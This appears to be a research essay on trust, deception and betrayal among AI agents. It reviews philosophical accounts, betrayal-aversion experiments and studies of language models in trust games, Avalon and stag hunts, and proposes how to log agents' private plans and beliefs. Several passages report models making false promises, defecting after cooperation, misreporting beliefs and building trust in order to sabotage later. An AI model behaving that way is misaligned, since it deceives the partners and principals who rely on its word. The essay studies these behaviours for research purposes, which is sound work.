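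Ferrario's account of trust appeals to experimenters because they can measure how much someone monitors an AI system. However, he deliberately separates trust from expectations of goodwill and from moral attributes. If a system fails someone who had stopped checking it, we can use his account to conclude that the person trusted it too much, but not that it betrayed them.

### The people behind the system

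Many of these writers hold that when an AI system fails someone, people rather than the system commit any betrayal. Ryan says the developers or users breach the trust by not taking adequate precautions. Al adds that developers can respond to trust and blame, so it makes sense to direct both at them.

According to Ryan, Buechner and Tavani argue that people can trust a whole network of humans, organisations and artificial agents. They borrow the idea of *default trust* from Walker, who observed that people expect those in a particular place, such as a city, to follow its norms, often without thinking about it or having anyone specific in mind. One of their examples is an eBay auction. Ryan replies that the bidders trust the company and its staff but only rely on its algorithms. He also responds to their example of an airline. A passenger may resent the airline for bad service without resenting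 anyone who works there, so he finds it unclear why the passenger should trust its software. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) also attribute trust to a network, but one in which humans still play a fundamental role.

Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian to send to Roxane. She falls in love with an imaginary man who has Christian's face and writes Cyrano's words.

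The answer for B depends on what its principal did. If the principal told B to promise half and keep everything, B played the part of Christian and the principal betrayed A, or whoever A was acting for. If the principal told B only to maximise profit, and never considered what B might promise, the principal was careless. Neglect can be enough to violate trust on Jackson's account, but O'Neil's account requires the principal to have known about the trust.

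In the hardest case, the principal told B to keep its promises, the developer tested B thoroughly, and B kept the money anyway. No person seems to have betrayed anyone. Andreas Matthias argues that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for learning machines they can't fully control. Ryan replies that somebody must answer for the harm, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny all responsibility when a fault in its car's decision-making causes a crash. He is right that the carmaker should pay. But companies can owe compensation for accidents that involve no bad faith, so the payment wouldn't show that the carmaker had betrayed anyone.

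Each view depends on a premise that its supporters would have to give up in order to change their minds.

| View | Premise its supporters would have to give up |
|---|---|
| Machines can't betray (Ryan) | A betrayer must be capable of feeling goodwill or be a proper target for blame, and machines are neither |
| Machines can't betray (Al) | Trusting an AI system doesn't affect what it does |
| Some robots can betray (Danaher) | Consistent behaviour is enough evidence of friendship, so a relation with a robot can be thick |
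| Any betrayal belongs to the people behind the system | Only people and their organisations can owe the loyalty or honesty that betrayal violates |

Al's premise is the easiest to test. Ryan's premise about feelings may be impossible to test to everyone's satisfaction, because Danaher's opponents don't accept behaviour as sufficient evidence. It makes sense to look first at the people behind the system, because this settles many cases without resolving that dispute. But it may not trace every broken promise to a person who betrayed someone.

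### Whether a program can trust

B can betray A's trust only if A trusted B. Mariarosaria Taddeo developed the concept of *e-trust* for digital settings, including those in which artificial agents deal only with one another. According to Ferrario, Taddeo sees e-trust as the result of a rational choice by one artificial agent in its dealings with others, and as a way to reduce the effort an agent needs to reach its goal.

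For example, suppose A plans to make 20 transfers to B and can pay 1 to inspect B's accounts before each one. Inspecting every time costs 20. If A stops after the first five inspections find nothing wrong, it spends only 5, but if B cheats, A may lose money before it notices.

Programs can clearly do this. But A might stop inspecting only because payment seems likely, as it might stop testing a reliable cable. Trust, as defined here, also requires A to expect *of* B that it pay, so that a failure to pay would be more than bad luck. Grodzinsky and colleagues tried to define a basic kind of trust that would cover people, machines and mixtures of the two, but Ferrario notes that their account consists only of high-level principles on topics such as delegation and risk.

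Buechner and Tavani's default trust includes the missing expectation. They also describe it as habitual and involving little or no conscious reflection, which may make it easier to attribute to a program. A could show this expectation in how it responds to failure. If a network fault loses a payment, A might try again. If B withholds the same amount after promising to pay it, A might demand an explanation, refuse further dealings and warn other agents. If A consistently made this distinction, it would be holding B to its promise, at least in its behavior. Danaher's standard would support calling this trust, but Ryan's reasoning suggests that it isn't, because the broken promise doesn't matter to A.

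### Who is wronged when the victim is a program

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trusting requires being vulnerable, particularly to betrayal. A may not be vulnerable, because the credit it lost belonged to its principal. If nothing matters to A, as Ryan's view implies, B's failure to pay didn't harm A.

Danaher thinks that when we are unsure whether we owe duties to something, we should err on the side of including it. This is a good reason for people to treat A carefully, but a weaker reason to conclude that B betrayed A, because a precaution against mistreating something that might have interests isn't evidence that it has them.

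Even if B can't wrong A, it may wrong A's principal. When a company's buyer accepts a promise from a supplier, the supplier owes the goods to the company. In the same way, A accepted B's promise on behalf of A's principal, who has a complaint when the money doesn't arrive.

Whether this complaint is about betrayal depends on what the principal knew and expected. One principal might have dealt with B's firm for years and told A to rely on its word. That principal trusted the firm, and the firm probably knew it. Another might have told A to deal with whoever offered the best terms, without ever having heard of B. The second principal trusted A to choose well but placed no trust in B that could be betrayed. On O'Neil's account, this principal is only the victim of a broken promise. If agents often deal with strangers like this, many of their broken promises won't betray any person's trust.

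An investigator could avoid the dispute by calling what B did a *breach*, meaning that B led A to rely on it to do something and then didn't do it. This word is good enough for predicting or preventing such failures, since B is equally dangerous to deal with whether or not A can be wronged. But it doesn't distinguish a promise that B never meant to keep from one that it later dropped, so the investigator should separately record what B planned when it made the promise. It also leaves open who owes compensation or an apology to whom, whereas "B betrayed A" suggests an answer that may identify the wrong parties. Ryan also worries that attributing trust to machines draws attention away from the companies responsible for them.

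### How people respond

People may feel betrayed by machines even if philosophers think the feeling is unjustified. Economists have studied a related reaction called *betrayal aversion*, which makes people less willing to take a risk when the bad outcome would result from another person's choice rather than from chance.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured betrayal aversion in an experiment with 145 students. Some of the students were decision makers, who chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid them either $15 or $8. In the trust game, a second participant decided the outcome of the gamble, and could either give both of them $15 or keep $22 and leave the decision maker with $8. In another version, chance decided between the same two outcomes and the second participant made no choice. In a third, chance decided and there was no second participant.

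The decision makers stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would accept the risk. The experimenters then compared this minimum with the real probability. In the trust game, the real probability was the proportion of second participants in the session who chose to share the money. In the chance versions, the experimenters had fixed it in advance and sealed it in an envelope. If the real probability was at least as high as the decision maker's minimum, the decision maker took the risk. Otherwise they got $10. Nobody could gain by lying about their minimum, because it had no effect on the real probability.

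Someone who cares only about their own expected payoff should accept any probability *p* for which

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 10

which means any *p* of at least 2/7, or about 0.29. In the trust game, 9 of the 31 second participants chose to share, which is also 0.29. Bohnet and Zeckhauser therefore used 29 white marbles and 71 black ones to decide the outcome in the chance versions.

| Who decides the outcome | Decision makers | Mean minimum probability | Median |
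|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with no second participant | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Chance, with a second participant | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The second participant | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The last two versions had the same payoffs for both participants, but decision makers demanded much better odds when a person decided, and the difference was statistically significant. If people value every dollar equally and betrayal only makes the bad outcome worse, someone who demands odds of 0.54 treats the $8 as if it were worth about $4.10, because 15 × 0.54 + 4.10 × 0.46 is roughly 10. At odds of 0.32, the same $8 is worth about $7.65. On these assumptions, the prospect of betrayal is as bad as losing about $3.50 more.

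Bohnet and Zeckhauser mention that the difference could also arise because people dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger, or putting someone in an uncomfortable position. They favour betrayal aversion because in other experiments employers have paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. Those experiments show that people resent betrayal, but they don't show that resentment explains the whole difference.

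*Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the difference at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

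INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* extends the idea to machines. It is based on *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, in which Vanneste and Puranam suggest three effects of an AI system seeming more able to think, plan and act for itself. People will see it as more capable, so they will trust it more. They will pay more attention to whether the system is trustworthy and less to whether its designer is. They will also expect to feel worse if it violates their trust, which makes them more reluctant to trust it. Giving a self-driving car a name and a voice could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on which effect is strongest.

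Vanneste and Puranam offer no data to support these theoretical propositions. Researchers could test the third by adding an AI system to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's design as another possible decider. However, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI system in the second role of a trust game is unlikely to value money as people do. Participants might accept worse odds from it because they think $22 doesn't tempt it, rather than because they would mind its betrayal less. The experimenters should also ask about the system's maker, since people may feel betrayed by the company. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) distinguished trust in a system's creator from trust in the system, and ran four randomised experiments on how one carries over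 to the other.

Everett and colleagues describe a study whose participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They add that whether people talk this way is a separate question from whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust. Ryan could accept the result and say that the participants' trust is misplaced. Feeling betrayed doesn't prove betrayal either, since people also get angry with the weather. If people felt nothing when a machine failed them, that wouldn't rule out betrayal, because they might be underestimating the machine.

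Evidence of this kind is more relevant to the concept of betrayal if we can partly decide where its boundaries lie. We might then choose how to use "trust" and "betrayal" by looking at the effects. For example, experiments could test whether calling software a betrayer makes people more wary of it or more forgiving of its maker.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser studied people deciding whether to trust, so their results are little evidence about A. An experimenter could ask A for the lowest odds of a good outcome it would accept when B decides the outcome and when a random device does. If A demanded better odds when B decides, it would be distinguishing another agent's choice from bad luck, as people do. But A might have learned to do so from human writing, and the difference wouldn't show that a betrayal would harm A.

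## Recording trust and its breach in a game

Suppose two language models play the all-or-nothing trust game, in which A can pass its 10 to B, and B can split the resulting 30 equally or keep it all. If the experimenter records only the moves and payoffs, every game in which A passes and B keeps the money looks the same, whether B planned to cheat, changed its mind or never promised anything.

Some studies measure betrayal from moves alone. In the repeated trust game of *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a model's "betrayal rate" is how often it defects in the round after its opponent cooperates. This is a reasonable way to compare how opportunistic models are, but a model could have a high rate against opponents that never trusted it. Applying the definitions of deception, manipulation and betrayal requires a record of more than the moves.

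### What to log

Each item in the log helps to answer a different question about each wrong.

| What to record | Deception | Manipulation | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Did B say or imply something false? | Did B repeat itself, or bury A in text? | Did B promise anything? |
| B's private plan | Did B believe what it said? | Did B mean to get around A's judgement? | Did B plan the breach, or decide on it later? |
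| A's estimate of the chance that B will share | Did A come to hold a false belief? | Did A act against its own estimate? | Did A trust B? |
| The risk A took | Did A act on the false belief? | Did B get the choice it wanted? | Did A rely on B, and for how much? |
| B's estimate of A's estimate | Did B expect A to believe it? | Did B know that A doubted it? | Did B know that A trusted it? |
| B's action | Did B's statement turn out to be true anyway? | Did B use what it had gained against A? | Did B fail to do what A trusted it to do? |
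| Payoffs | Did A do worse than it would have without the message? | Did the influence harm A? | What did the breach cost A? |

The experimenter should ask for A's estimate before B's message and again just before A moves, because a single estimate can't show whether B changed it. B should also state its plan at the same two points. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether B changed its mind in time to warn A or only after the money arrived.

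Other conditions depend on facts from outside the game. Jackson counts trust only if the truster had good grounds for it, so A should give reasons with its estimate. The conditions in Margalit and Stout depend on what relationship A and B already had. The log should also include both agents' instructions, since A may have been instructed to pass the money.

To find out what would have happened otherwise, an experimenter has to replay the game. With a language model, the experimenter can save the conversation at any point and continue it many times with one thing changed. If A passes in 80 of 100 replays with B's promise and in 30 of 100 without it, the promise made a difference. One replay with the promise and one without would show little, since the same model often answers the same prompt differently.

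### Asking about a belief without changing it

Asking A for its estimate can affect what it does next. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), some language models had to consider what the other players would do, or what the others expected of them, before they made a plan. Language about opponents appeared in 28% of plans without these prompts, in 43% after the question about actions and in 51% after the question about expectations. The models almost always played worse as a result, because the best move in these games didn't depend on the opponents at all. (Gemini was nearly immune.)

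Experiments with people have a similar problem. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) explains that paying people for accurate predictions can distort their other decisions. Someone who earns a bonus for predicting B's reply might pass the money just to have a reply to predict. Some experiments avoid this by asking players to predict the other player's response to every possible action. In the trust game, A would predict what B would do if given the money, even if A kept it.

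With language models, a simpler remedy is to copy A's conversation just before A moves, ask one copy for the estimate and let the other play. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer could influence the other.

The copy's estimate may not be what guides the player's decision, but Yamin and colleagues' two tests can help check this. One test compares games in which A gives the same estimate, such as 0.6. If the estimate includes everything A knows about B, A should pass equally often to the Bs that go on to share and to those that don't. If A passes more often to the ones that share, it knew something that its estimate left out. The other test checks whether A passes more often as its estimate rises, as it should if the estimate guides its decision.

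Yamin and colleagues ran these tests on medical diagnoses, using Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others. Decisions usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception. Stated probabilities are an imperfect but useful guide to what a model will do, at least in diagnosis. The tests can't rule out that a model deliberately misreports its beliefs.

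An estimate can guide A's choice even if it is badly wrong. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) also measured models' beliefs separately from their choice of action. The stated beliefs misplaced roughly a quarter of the probability relative to the game's equilibrium. Even so, two of the models, Qwen and Mistral, acted in line with their stated beliefs where their actions responded to the state of the game. This is enough for most accounts of betrayal, which require that A trusted B but not that A calculated the odds correctly.

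Researchers with access to a model's internals can estimate its beliefs without asking it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) estimates hidden facts about a game from the internal activity that feeds into the model's choice, and treats these estimates as the model's beliefs. However, a model can contain information it never uses, so the study separately measures how far the model's actions follow these beliefs.

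### Probabilities, ratings and risks

A stated probability is easy to interpret in the trust game because A should pass only if its estimate is above two thirds. An estimate of 0.8 explains why A passes, but if A passes at 0.4, there must be another reason, such as generosity, an instruction or pressure from B. Even at 0.8, A may only be gambling, and the comparison with a random device can check for this.

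Ratings, such as the 1 to 5 scores that Shi and colleagues collect after each round, are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. A player that always keeps the money is perfectly predictable, and it isn't obvious whether that should raise or lower its score. Ratings can also move independently of behaviour. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents running on the same model build up trust in several ways, including three rounds of friendly conversation and a system prompt that described a long collaboration. They then measured trust by three methods:

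- an 18-question survey that psychologists designed for people in close relationships
- 36 investment games with budgets from $10 to $100,000
- how often an agent changed its answer to a contentious question after reading a counterargument.

GPT-4o reported much more trust in its partner after friendly conversation but invested little more money. DeepSeek-V3's survey answers barely changed. It invested less when the stakes were high, yet friendly conversation made it much easier to persuade, even though the counterarguments were identical. Across all the ways of building trust, the correlations between different types of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. These models are no longer current, but self-reported trust is probably still unreliable, since Buyl and colleagues suspect the high scores came from a tendency to please.

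This doesn't show which of the measures captures trust. The friendly conversation was unrelated to the contentious questions, so the persuasion test may have measured how easy the agent was to manipulate.

The remaining option is to measure the risk an agent accepts. In a trust game with a sliding amount, this is the amount A sends. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured it by how often an agent paid to check a teammate's work. Four agents each solved one part of a password. They could escape only if one of them submitted the whole password, and a wrong submission killed the agent that made it. If no agent submitted a password in a round, the game eliminated an agent at random. Checking another agent's part cost one coin from a starting budget of four.

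Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth, D, followed a script that determined when it would be right. Some models are more cautious than others, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong only in the first game |
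|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks once they remembered a reliable team. One early mistake by D eliminated this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not change Sonnet's total. Excessive checking was also dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks, and in the games where D made mistakes, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password.

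Chen argues that the models weren't just saving coins, because their checking depended on D's record. The spacing of D's mistakes also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after two mistakes in a row, but only 24% when the two mistakes were further apart. Chen takes this as a sign that the models weren't just counting evidence, although two mistakes in a row could also reasonably suggest a lasting fault.

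Chen deliberately uses "trust" in a narrow sense, and the results would look much the same if D were a measuring instrument. D made no promises and never chose to fail. Much of the reduction in checks also had little to do with D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at D, so most of the checks it later stopped making were on its other teammates. An agent's willingness to accept risk is good evidence that it relied on another agent, but to show trust, an experimenter also needs evidence that it expected something *of* the other.

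### Seven versions of the trust game

With a full log, an investigator can distinguish games that end the same way. These seven games all use the payoffs above. A starts with an estimate of 0.4, except where it is hopeful. If A believes a promise, its estimate rises to 0.8.

| Case | B's plan | B's messages | A's estimate when it moves | A's move | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
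| False promise, broken | Keep | Promises to share | 0.8 | Passes | Keeps | 0, 30 |
| Sincere promise, dropped | Share, until the money arrives | Promises to share | 0.8 | Passes | Keeps | 0, 30 |
| Sincere promise, withdrawn | Share, then keep | Promises, then tells A it will keep the money | 0 | Doesn't pass | None | 10, 0 |
| False promise, honoured | Keep, until the money arrives | Promises to share | 0.8 | Passes | Shares | 15, 15 |
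| False promise, disbelieved | Keep | Promises to share | 0.4 | Doesn't pass | None | 10, 0 |
| No promise, hopeful A | Keep | None | 0.7 | Passes | Keeps | 0, 30 |
| No promise, pressure | Keep | Repeats its request twenty times | 0.4 | Passes | Keeps | 0, 30 |

Four of the seven games have identical moves and payoffs. Comparing B's plan, announcement and action, as Shi and colleagues do, can distinguish the three promises that A acted on. This comparison doesn't show whether A believed a promise, and it has no category for pressure.

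To classify the games, we again assume that A and B can trust each other and have obligations to each other. They are strangers with no joint project. When A believes a promise, it has good reason to trust B to be honest and to pay, and B knows this. In the pressure case, B knows that A tends to give in to repetition.

| Account | False promise, broken | Sincere promise, dropped | Sincere promise, withdrawn | False promise, honoured | False promise, disbelieved | No promise, hopeful A | No promise, pressure |
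|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deception, traditional | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deception, regret | Yes (10) | Yes (10) | Neutral (0) | Altruistic (−5) | Neutral (0) | Neutral (0) | Yes (10) |
| Deception, Sobel | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation, trickery or pressure | Trickery | No | No | Trickery | Attempted trickery | No | Pressure |
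| Manipulation, Cohen (2018) | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Jackson | Betrayal | Abandonment | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| O'Neil | Betrayal of trust | Betrayal of trust | Arguably betrayal of trust | Betrays trust in B's honesty only | No | No | No |
| Margalit | Exploitation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shklar | Perhaps betrayal | Perhaps betrayal | Perhaps betrayal | No | No | No | No |
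| Stout | Breach of trust only | Breach of trust only | Breach of trust at most | No | No | No | No |

The definition from structural causal games isn't included because it depends on how A and B would have acted if things had been different, which a single game can't show.

The measures of deception differ most. Regret is calculated without reference to B's intentions, so a promise B meant but later dropped is scored like a lie, and a promise B never meant to keep but kept anyway is scored as altruism. If the calculation uses the payoff A actually received, pressure also counts as deception, even though A's beliefs never changed.

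Sobel's definition counts three more cases as deception than the traditional one does, because it asks whether B could have left A better informed. When A disbelieves the false promise, it still gives B's real plan only a 0.6 chance. If B had admitted the plan, A would probably have believed it, since B had nothing to gain from a false confession. For the same reason, B's silence towards the hopeful A is deceptive on this definition, if silence counts as a message. The traditional definition excludes this case because B did nothing to cause A's hope. (For Sobel's definition, the "truth" here is B's plan at the time of the message, so a sincere promise isn't deceptive even if B later drops it.)

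The two accounts of manipulation disagree only about ordinary lies, which Cohen's excludes because they leave the victim's judgement working normally. Both count the pressure as manipulation, but no account of betrayal covers it, because A never trusted B. A study that looked only for broken promises would therefore miss one of the clearest wrongs in the table.

The hopeful A may well have trusted B. But Jackson requires that B accepted the trust, and O'Neil requires that B had an obligation to share, and neither condition was met. Shklar's entries again depend on whether a promise to pay counts as a promise of loyalty. Margalit and Stout find no betrayal between strangers who have taken no side.

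The case is harder to classify when B withdraws its promise before A passes. On Jackson's account, trusting means giving someone discretion over something one values, and A had not yet handed anything over. O'Neil holds that a timely warning doesn't excuse breaking a promise, but B promised to share *if A passed*, and A never did, so B did not strictly break it. However, O'Neil also thinks an obligation limits which reasons a person may give weight to, and B gave up its promise because it preferred 30 to 15.

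How the dropped promise is classified can depend on when B changed its mind. Suppose B did so just before A passed the money and said nothing. B would have used A's trust to get the money while hiding its real intention, which is close to Jackson's description of a betrayer even though the promise was sincere when B made it. Some definitions of deception would also apply, because they include keeping someone from giving up a false belief. Only the second record of B's plan would show that B changed its mind before the transfer.

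### Letting an agent down

Economists have a way to measure how far one player falls short of another's expectations. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, one player lets another down if its choice leaves the other with less money than they expected. Their model belongs to *psychological game theory*, in which players can care about beliefs as well as payoffs. In its simplest form, for the trust game:

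let-down = max(0, A's expected payoff − A's actual payoff)

B's utility = B's payoff − *θ* × let-down

The number *θ* is B's guilt weight. If it is zero, B cares only about money. Because of the max, B gets no credit for giving A more than A expected.

Suppose A's estimate is 0.8 when it passes. It expects 0.8 × 15 = 12. If B keeps everything, A gets nothing and the let-down is 12, so B's utility is 30 − 12*θ*. If B shares, A gets 15, which is more than it expected, so B's utility is simply 15. B does at least as well by sharing if

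15 ≥ 30 − 12*θ*

which means that *θ* must be at least 1.25. In general, if A's estimate is *p*, the weight must be at least 1/*p*. It is about 1.43 when *p* is 0.7, and 1 when A is certain that B will share.

This is one explanation for why cheap talk might work. If a promise raises A's expectations, it also raises the guilt B would feel for keeping the money, so some Bs share that otherwise wouldn't, and A's belief in the promise is partly self-fulfilling. Even without a promise, a B that knows A cares only about money can infer from the transfer that A's estimate was at least two thirds, because A would not have passed otherwise. A must therefore expect at least 10, so any B with a weight of 1.5 or more should share.

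B can't see A's estimate, so its choice depends on what it thinks A expects. With a weight of 1.3, B would share if it thought A's estimate was 0.8 but keep the money if it thought the estimate was 0.7. This is another reason to record B's estimate of A's estimate. An experimenter could also tell B different values for A's estimate and see when it starts to share. If B is a language model, the weight would describe how it responds to expectations but would not show that it feels guilt. The model might also take a high value as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

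Battigalli and Dufwenberg's full version subtracts any let-down that B couldn't have avoided. Suppose A expects 12, but an unexpected transfer fee limits what A can receive to 9. If B keeps everything, A is let down by 12, but 3 of that was unavoidable, so B's guilt depends only on the other 9.

They also describe players who dislike being blamed. In their example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob can each steal it. If only one of them steals, Cleo loses everything but can't tell who did it. A thief who feels guilty about letting Cleo down gains 2 and loses 2*θ*, where *θ* is the weight the thief puts on guilt, so a weight above 1 is enough to prevent the theft. A thief who cares only about being blamed loses half as much if Cleo suspects both equally, so the weight must be at least 2. An experimenter could test for this in the trust game by sometimes telling B that A will blame a software fault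 if no money arrives. If B then keeps the money more often, it is probably responding to blame.

A let-down does not by itself show that A was wronged. The hopeful A expected 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 and got nothing, so B let it down by 10.5 but did not betray it on any account of betrayal. The A that gave in to pressure expected only 6, so its let-down was smaller, even though B manipulated it. When B lied and then relented, A was not let down at all. If the size of the let-down determined the size of the wrong, agents could mistreat a partner more freely the less it expected of them. An agent that unreasonably expected all 30 back would also have a complaint against a B that shared equally.

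The measure also depends on when the experimenter asks A what it expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use the expectation a player has before the game starts. In a game with promises, it makes more sense to use A's estimate at the time A passes the money, since the promise may have raised that estimate. If B withdraws its promise in time, A gets 10, which is 2 less than it expected after the promise but exactly what it expected after the withdrawal.

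Baier used "let down" for something worse than disappointment. The economists' term is closer to disappointment, because it requires only an expectation *that* the money will arrive and a choice that prevents this. By their definition, Kant would have let his neighbours down if he had slept in and this had cost them money. To decide whether B wronged A, an investigator still has to ask whether B owed A anything and how A came to expect the money.

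### Reputation in repeated games of Avalon

Two studies from 2026 track something like trust in groups of language models. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) uses Avalon, a game in which some players secretly belong to an evil team. In the five-player version, two evil players who know each other's identity face three good players. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and the group votes on it. Evil players on the team can secretly make the mission fail, and evil wins the game after three failed missions.

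Ellawela ran 188 games with agents based on GPT-5.1. In the main series, the same five named agents played 50 games in a row with random roles. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and the agents wrote short observations about each other, which they could read in later games. The agents used these memories in their discussions, where Ellawela found 105 references to past games.

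To measure reputation, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the observations. After 20 games, Alice had 76 and Diana 63, while Bob had 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana took part in 150 approved missions between them, 46% more than Bob and Eve's 103. The difference was still 38% excluding the times when leaders chose themselves.

These results show that what agents wrote about each other correlated with whom they later chose. They are weaker evidence that the agents trusted each other. The comparison comes from one series of games and two agents on each side, all running on the same model. Evil leaders may also choose a player for reasons other than trust, such as knowing that the player is their partner.

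The word count also reflects both an agent's character and its luck in drawing roles. The agents knew everyone's role when they wrote their observations, and they called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. An agent could therefore earn a better reputation just by drawing good roles more often. Roles are assigned at random, so an agent's past roles don't help predict which side it will be on next, and Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

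Ellawela also counted games in which evil players let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. This happened in 9 of 12 games (75%) at medium or high reasoning effort, and in 27 of 76 low-effort games (36%) from the other series. It happened in none of the six low-effort games from the same series as the 12, and was slightly more common at medium effort than at high. With so few games, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

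Ellawela interprets evil players' early cooperation as building trust to exploit it, which would fit Jackson's account of betrayal. But the first mission has only two members, so an evil player who sabotages it becomes one of two suspects. An evil player might cooperate just to avoid that suspicion. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter would need to record the evil player's plan before the mission. Asking copies of the good players before and after the mission how likely each player was to be evil would show whether the cooperation had won their trust. The study recorded neither the plans nor these estimates, and its prompts told evil players to deceive the others.

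### Stag hunts with altered reports

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents can't rely on each other's reports. In its stag hunt, each agent chooses Stag or Hare. Hare always yields 2, while Stag yields 4 if enough agents choose it and nothing otherwise. With five agents and a threshold of three, an agent maximizing its expected payoff should choose Stag if it thinks each of the others is at least about 39% likely to do so.

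Liu and colleagues tested seven models in groups of two, three and five agents. All agents in a group ran on the same model. They chose in a fixed order and could see the reports of those before them. In each group, the program secretly picked some agents and reversed their choices. If one of them chose Stag, the program reported Hare, had the same model write a reason for choosing Hare, and used Hare to calculate the payoffs.

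They calculated success from both the agents' original choices and the reversed ones. In groups of five with a threshold of three, the two results diverged sharply as the program reversed the choices of more agents.

| Agents whose choices the program reversed | Success by original choices | Success after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of this collapse results directly from the program reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one Stag remains and the hunt fails. The agents also became somewhat more cautious. An unaltered agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when all earlier reports in the round were Stag than when none were. Anyone who saw only the final outcomes would have greatly overestimated the change in the agents' behaviour. A log of the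 trust game should therefore record B's choice separately from the payment the program makes.

Liu and colleagues compared the agents' choices with simple rules for predicting what others would do, rather than measuring trust directly. A rule that used only the share of Stag reports so far matched 82.9% of 2,852 choices. A rule that gave more weight to agents whose past reports had agreed with the outcome of the hunt matched 85.0%. If this weight measured trust, keeping track of individual agents would seem to improve the match very little.

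But the weight can end up higher for the wrong agents. Every agent starts with a weight of 1. Suppose all five choose Stag and the program reverses four of those choices to Hare. The hunt fails, so the four Hare reports match the outcome and those agents keep a weight of 1. The one agent whose Stag report was genuine drops to 0.5. Liu and colleagues warn that the weights measure neither truthfulness nor the models' own trust. The researchers never asked agents how likely the others were to choose Stag, although they prompted each agent to consider whether it trusted the others.

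The experiment also has no betrayer. The agents whose choices the program reversed had not decided to mislead anyone, and the others did not know that reversals were possible. The reports were also accurate about the choices that counted, since the program paid everyone according to the same reversed choices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that to isolate the effect of misleading reports, an experiment would need to change the reports but carry out the original choices. A test of betrayal would also have the others estimate how likely an agent was to keep its word, then let that agent decide for itself whether to announce Stag and then choose Hare.

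## Measuring betrayal from promises and actions

The simplest way to look for betrayal in a game is to compare what an agent announced with what it did. Two studies from 2026 did this with language models in the same six games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the experimenters supplied the announcements, and each model decided only whether to act on them. Shi and colleagues later asked each model for a private plan, then let it write its own announcement.

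| Game | Choices | What an agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish minus an equal share of the bill |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going if more do, 0 for staying |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Its catch, or nothing if the group takes more than three fish per agent |
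| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The tokens it keeps plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 × the lowest effort in the group − 2 × its own effort |

### Four ways to break an announcement

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* describes a two-stage game. All the players publicly announce an action, then each sees the announcements and privately chooses what to do. Players can depart from their announcements without penalty. In the experiment, however, each model played alone. It received a prompt containing its own announcement and those of the other players, and was asked for its actual action and a brief reason.

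The researchers first worked out how tempting each situation was. They assumed that everyone else would act as announced, and compared the best payoff the agent could get with its payoff from keeping its own announcement:

deception incentive = max *u*(*a*, *o*) − *u*(*s*, *o*)

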